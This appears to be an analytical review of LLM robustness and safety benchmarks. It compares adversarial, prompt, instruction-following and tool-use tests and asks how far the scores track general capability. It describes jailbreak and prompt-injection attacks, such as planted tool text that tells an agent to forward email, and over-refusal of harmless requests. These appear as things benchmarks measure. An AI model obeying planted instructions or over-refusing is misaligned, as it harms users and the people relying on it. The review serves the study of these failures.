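Benchmarks in the same category can test quite different things. The table compares eleven benchmarks by what changes, who chooses the change, what the model should do and how the score combines the results. The second column gives the category, out of the four, that best fits each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Category | What changes | Who chooses the change | Correct behaviour | Score |
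|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | Adversarial | The text to classify | Attack programs and people, aiming at older models | Same label | Average over examples that fooled those models |
| HarmBench | Adversarial | The prompt that carries a harmful request | Attack programs and people | Refuse | Average over prompts |
| AgentDojo | Adversarial | Text that a tool returns | An attacker, in advance | Finish the user's task and ignore the text | Average |
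| PromptRobust | Prompt | The instruction | Often a program that searches for the most damaging edit | Same answer | Close to a worst case |
| Brittlebench | Prompt | Spelling, padding, context or phrasing | Rules that ignore the model's answers | Same answer | Average for each kind of edit |
| FormatSpread | Prompt | Layout | A program that searches for the best and worst layouts | Same answer | Best minus worst |
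| IFEval | Instruction-following | Nothing | Nobody | Meet every requirement | Average |
| IFEval++ | Instruction-following | Wording or requirements | A language model | Meet the requirement, which sometimes changes | Worst of ten versions |
| IH-Benchmark | Instruction-following | A conflicting instruction from the user or a tool | The designers | Obey whoever has more authority | Average |
| RoTBench | Tool-use | Names of tools and arguments | Fixed rules | Same call | Average |
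| ToolRobustBench | Tool-use | Requests, tools, errors or results | Fixed rules | Usually the same result | Average |

Several of these benchmarks fit more than one category. PromptRobust uses some of the same attack programs as AdvGLUE, so its method is closer to AdvGLUE's than to Brittlebench's. AgentDojo's prompt injections involve three of the four categories. ToolRobustBench includes unclear requests from users, which would fit under prompt robustness.

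Scoring rules also differ between benchmarks in the same category. A model that fails badly with one unusual layout would have a large spread in FormatSpread, but the same failure would barely affect its average score over many layouts. A model can therefore do well on one measure of prompt robustness and poorly on another, even if both are accurate.

Correct behaviour differs most among the adversarial benchmarks. A model passes AdvGLUE by doing the task and HarmBench by refusing the request. If both benchmarks measured the same property, models that did well on one would tend to do well on the other.

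### The Safetywashing analysis of 2024

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general ability. They calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models in three steps:

1. Collect the models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and rescale each test so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1.
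2. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most between models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1.
3. Use this weighted sum as the capability score.

If the weights were equal, at 1/√12 each, a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score 12/√12, or about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored −7.56. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 tests, so models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others.

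The capability correlation compares the ranking of models by this score with their ranking on a safety benchmark. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, near zero if they are unrelated, and negative if more capable models tend to do worse. Ren and colleagues scored jailbreak tests by the share of attacks that failed, so a higher score is better on every test in the table.

| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
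|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model (TAP) | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Jailbreaks found by automated search (GCG) | −28.4% | −9.2% |

ANLI scores correlate with capability as strongly as SAT and ACT mathematics scores correlate with each other. The SAT and ACT are American college entrance exams designed to measure similar skills.

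AdvGLUE's edits seem to have added little to the correlation between score and general ability, which was already 61.7% on the ordinary GLUE tasks that AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ alter. The analysis uses scores on the altered text rather than the drop from the clean score, so a capable model, which starts higher, can do well on AdvGLUE even if it loses as many points as a weak one. The correlation therefore shows that AdvGLUE scores depend heavily on general ability, but not whether capable models lose fewer points. AdvGLUE++ has a lower correlation, perhaps partly because its wrong labels weaken the link between ability and score.

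The negative correlations for jailbreaks are only weak evidence that jailbreak resistance got worse with capability in these models. With 26 models, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 39% in either direction one time in twenty, and only the correlation for TAP passes that threshold. The results are still good evidence that resistance did not improve with capability.

### What follows about the label "adversarial"

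Ren and colleagues warn against giving one property two names, such as calling general ability "robustness". The label "adversarial" has the opposite problem, because it covers scores that behave differently. If the same models were run on every test, the correlations in the table imply that AdvGLUE's correlation with the jailbreak tests could be at most 0.40 to 0.54, depending on the jailbreak test, and might be far lower. A company therefore can't use a good AdvGLUE score as evidence that a chatbot will resist jailbreaks.

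The reason the two kinds of test differ is less clear. Ren and colleagues distinguish static attacks from dynamic ones, which search for a model's weaknesses. But their jailbreaks were transfer attacks, made against other models, much like AdvGLUE's examples. A simpler explanation is that a more capable model is better at both working out the right label and carrying out a harmful request, so capability helps on AdvGLUE but not necessarily on a jailbreak test.

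Their results on image recognition suggest that searching for damaging changes to each input also matters. Accuracy on naturally difficult photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. When an attack searched for tiny, damaging changes to each image, the correlation was −41.8%, even though the correct label had not changed. An equivalent test for language models would run AdvGLUE's attacks separately against each model.

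### Jailbreaks and prompt injection in newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the ANLI and AdvGLUE analysis on current models. For jailbreaks, the closest study is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026). It measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, and jailbreak safety with 50 forbidden requests in three published jailbreak templates. The correlation between the two was 0.08 across 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, and 0.34 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.60) across a larger group of 41.

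The negative correlation found in 2024 did not reappear, but this may not be a trend, because the attacks had changed along with the models. A model's developer seemed to matter more than its capability. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly 57% of the remaining variation in how models ranked on jailbreak safety. HarmBench results also differed more between model families than between model sizes.

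They then compared agent-safety benchmarks on 18 of the models. InjecAgent tests resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that a user requests. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score (0.89 out of 1) but the second-worst InjecAgent score (0.32). GPT-4.1-nano had the best InjecAgent score (0.94) but scored only 0.42 on AgentHarm. The rankings may differ partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which raises weak models' scores.

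After the adjustment for capability, AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with the jailbreak test, which is unsurprising because both measure compliance with harmful requests. InjecAgent's correlation with the jailbreak test was only 0.21, which could easily be chance. Resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to prompt injection may therefore be separate properties, although a study of about 20 models could miss a moderate link.

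Capability seems to offer only limited protection against prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a statistically non-significant correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success in a large public competition. INFUSE's result was similar, at −0.28. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, which analyses an earlier competition (2025), reports that OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates.

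### Refusal without an attack

Refusing a plain harmful request is different from continuing to refuse under attack. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied refusal and other kinds of safety using eight benchmarks and 134 models. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so the two benchmarks ranked models similarly. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with a test that rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more harmful requests therefore also tended to refuse more of these harmless ones.

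The study used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying traits that could explain why scores rise and fall together. One trait explained 47% of the variation in scores, and three together explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

The contextual-harm trait is the least convincing. It links AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with Health-ORSC, a health benchmark. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks that the researchers scored by matching text, so the trait may partly reflect the scoring method. A robustness study could have the same problem if, for example, it scored all its attacks with LLM judges and all its reworded prompts by exact matching.

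Even HarmBench's requests don't all measure the same property. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) estimates a correlation of 0.785 between a model's tendency to refuse plain requests and its tendency to refuse requests that come with background material. The tendency to refuse copyright requests correlates less with both, at 0.451 and 0.603. This makes sense because copyright requests also test what a model has memorised.

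*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that adding jailbreaks substantially reordered its safety rankings. Llama models looked safe when asked directly but became much less safe under attack, while Claude models were sometimes safer under attack than without one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests each system with and without jailbreaks and reports the drop in its rate of safe responses. AdvGLUE and HarmBench scores alone do not provide this drop.

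### Does robustness come from mastering a task?

The IBM-led study *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that prompt robustness is not a separate property. It tested nine open-weight models on six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging film reviews (IMDB) to answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

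They took 100 questions from each dataset and asked each one in 24 ways, combining:

- two phrasings
- two or four worked examples
- no noise, replaced spaces, or random text at both ends of the prompt
- two levels of randomness in the model's output

Their main measure, output consistency, is the share of questions for which a model gives the same answer all 24 times, whether or not that answer is right. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

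Part of this relationship is to be expected, because a model that is nearly always right has few chances to change its answer. But the effect of chance is smaller than one might think. If a model is right 96% of the time and its errors fall independently, the probability of 24 correct answers in a row is:

0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38

So it would be consistent on only about 38% of the questions. On IMDB, the models' accuracy was 95% to 97%, and their actual consistency was 81% to 94%. The models must have answered most questions correctly in every version and made their errors on a small number of questions.

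Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that once a model has mastered a task, robustness follows, and that researchers may not need to put so much effort into measuring it. The comparison with independent errors supports this less than it seems to, because a model will be more consistent than independent errors predict on any dataset that mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose a model always gets half the questions right and guesses on the other half, with a 50% chance of being right each time. Its accuracy is 75%, and independent errors would make it consistent on about 0.1% of questions. It would actually be consistent on about 50%, but few people would call it robust, since it changes its answer on every question it finds difficult.

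### Differences between datasets and differences between models

The 92.4% figure also combines differences between datasets with differences between models. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, while the models' scores on any one dataset were usually much closer together, so most of the relationship could come from differences between datasets. The figure shows that models are steadier on easy tasks, but a company choosing a model for one task needs to know whether models with similar accuracy are equally steady.

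Models with similar accuracy can differ in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a percentage point of each other in accuracy. However, gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% of the questions and gpt-oss-20b on 56%.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also use results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, which allow a direct comparison of 14 models on the same dataset. In the published scores, the correlation between performance and robustness is 0.98 on a set of questions about Wikipedia tables but −0.11 on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. Much of that difference is due to one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 4% on FinQA but had the highest robustness score, 0.63, because a model that is nearly always wrong has little room to vary. Without it, the correlation on FinQA is about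 0.61.

Accuracy can therefore predict consistency very well on one dataset and only moderately on another. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also note that they tested no closed models and made only light changes to prompts that preserved their meaning. They warn that the results may not extend to strong attacks, changes of meaning or tool use. Their evidence therefore concerns only prompt robustness, and doesn't show whether a model that handles email well will ignore a planted instruction to forward it.

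### Why the Princeton study reached a different conclusion

The Princeton study seems to contradict this. Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness did not vary systematically across GAIA's three difficulty levels. They suggest that robustness may depend more on a model's design or training than on its skill at a particular task, which is almost the opposite of the IBM-led team's explanation.

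Much of the disagreement arises because the teams measured different things. The Princeton score is a retention ratio, so it depends only on total accuracy under each wording. Suppose a model answers 45 of 100 hard questions correctly in one wording and 45 in another, but only 30 questions correctly in both. In the second wording, it loses 15 correct answers and gains 15 others, so its Princeton score is a perfect 1, but its output consistency is at most 70% because at least 30 of its answers changed.

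The IBM-led study contains signs of the same pattern. Phrasing, worked examples, noise and randomness had very little effect on average accuracy in any of the six datasets, including the hardest, so a ratio of average accuracies would probably have been close to 1 throughout and shown little relationship with difficulty. Both findings can be true because models change their answers more often on hard questions, but the changes often cancel out in the average.

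The two teams also treat wrong answers differently. Rabanser and colleagues found that some agents became more consistent over identical runs as GAIA's tasks got harder, probably because they failed every time. Their measure records only success or failure, so five different wrong answers count as consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare the answers themselves and would count the same five as inconsistent. A harder task can therefore make a model look more consistent on one measure and less consistent on the other.

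Other differences between the studies could also matter. The IBM-led team used short questions, mostly with a fixed set of possible answers, while GAIA's tasks require many steps. The Princeton team tested commercial models, and most of its scores for tool faults and altered interfaces were close to 1, so they could not vary much with difficulty.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be reliable, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until accuracy reaches 100%, two equally accurate agents can still differ in how predictable their failures are. This is a good reason to keep measuring robustness, although the IBM-led team is probably right that there is less to gain on a task that a model already gets right 99% of the time.

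### Evidence from one set of models

AgentPerturb comes closer to a direct test because it makes several kinds of change to the same tasks. For each of ten models, Xu and colleagues compared the share of its clean score that it lost with its score on a general capability index. More capable models tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. The published figures give rank correlations of about 0.3 on APEX-Agents and 0.4 on Toolathlon. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on the capability index but lost 4.4% and 46.6% of their clean scores, respectively, on APEX-Agents.

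The models' robustness on one set of tasks also barely predicted their robustness on the other, with a rank correlation of only about 0.05 between their losses on the two sets. This fits the IBM-led team's view that robustness is not a fixed trait of a model. But clean scores don't explain the losses well either, so robustness may depend on the combination of model and task. The low correlation may also come from noise in the clean scores.

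Xu and colleagues also examined which changes tended to harm the same tasks. Two changes to the same source of information, such as a tool's description, had more similar effects than two changes of the same type to different sources, such as missing information in a tool's description and in the user's message. This somewhat supports separating prompt and tool-use robustness, because they concern different sources. However, the similarities were only moderate, and AgentPerturb includes no attacks.

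### The study that is missing

No published study seems to score the same models on all four kinds of robustness and report the correlations between them. Kumar and Mishra describe how the dimensions might help or hinder one another. For instance, they suggest that lower sensitivity to prompts also makes a model less vulnerable to attacks. They present these links in a conceptual diagram rather than estimating them from scores.

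The missing study would need to test many models. Wang and colleagues first tested seven, found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety scores, and interpreted it as a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The table shows the approximate 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.5.

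| Number of models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.41 to 0.91 |
| 18 | 0.04 to 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

These intervals are too narrow, because models from the same developer often share data and training methods. In the 18-model comparison, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 depending on which developer was left out.

The study should also test each kind of robustness on variations of the same tasks. Otherwise, a low correlation between two kinds might only mean that one benchmark used film reviews and the other flight bookings. The airline agent could attempt each cancellation in its original form, with a misspelt request, with an extra requirement, with a tool that times out, and with an instruction planted in a web page. The attacks should include adaptive ones, and each should have a matching harmless case.

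Each version would need several runs, because noise makes correlations look weaker than they are. The usual formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Reliability here is the correlation between a test's scores and the scores it would give if repeated. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 between them will appear as 0.4. Two kinds of robustness could then look separate only because the tests were too short.

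Retention ratios can cause the opposite error. If a model scores 60% on a lucky clean run instead of its usual 50%, every ratio that uses that run will be a sixth too low. All four kinds of robustness will then seem to rise and fall together from model to model, even if they are unrelated. To avoid this, researchers could use a separate set of clean runs for each ratio and measure general ability on different tasks.

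Finally, the study would need a second set of tasks, such as work with spreadsheets. After adjusting for general ability, researchers could test whether a model's robustness to misspelling on airline tasks predicts its robustness to misspelling on spreadsheet tasks better than it predicts its robustness to timeouts on airline tasks. If so, prompt robustness would look like a separate property. If all four kinds of robustness predicted one another about equally well, a single robustness score would be enough. If results on airline tasks didn't predict results on spreadsheet tasks, a possibility that the comparison of APEX-Agents and Toolathlon weakly supports, a company would learn little from any general benchmark and would have to test the model on its own work.
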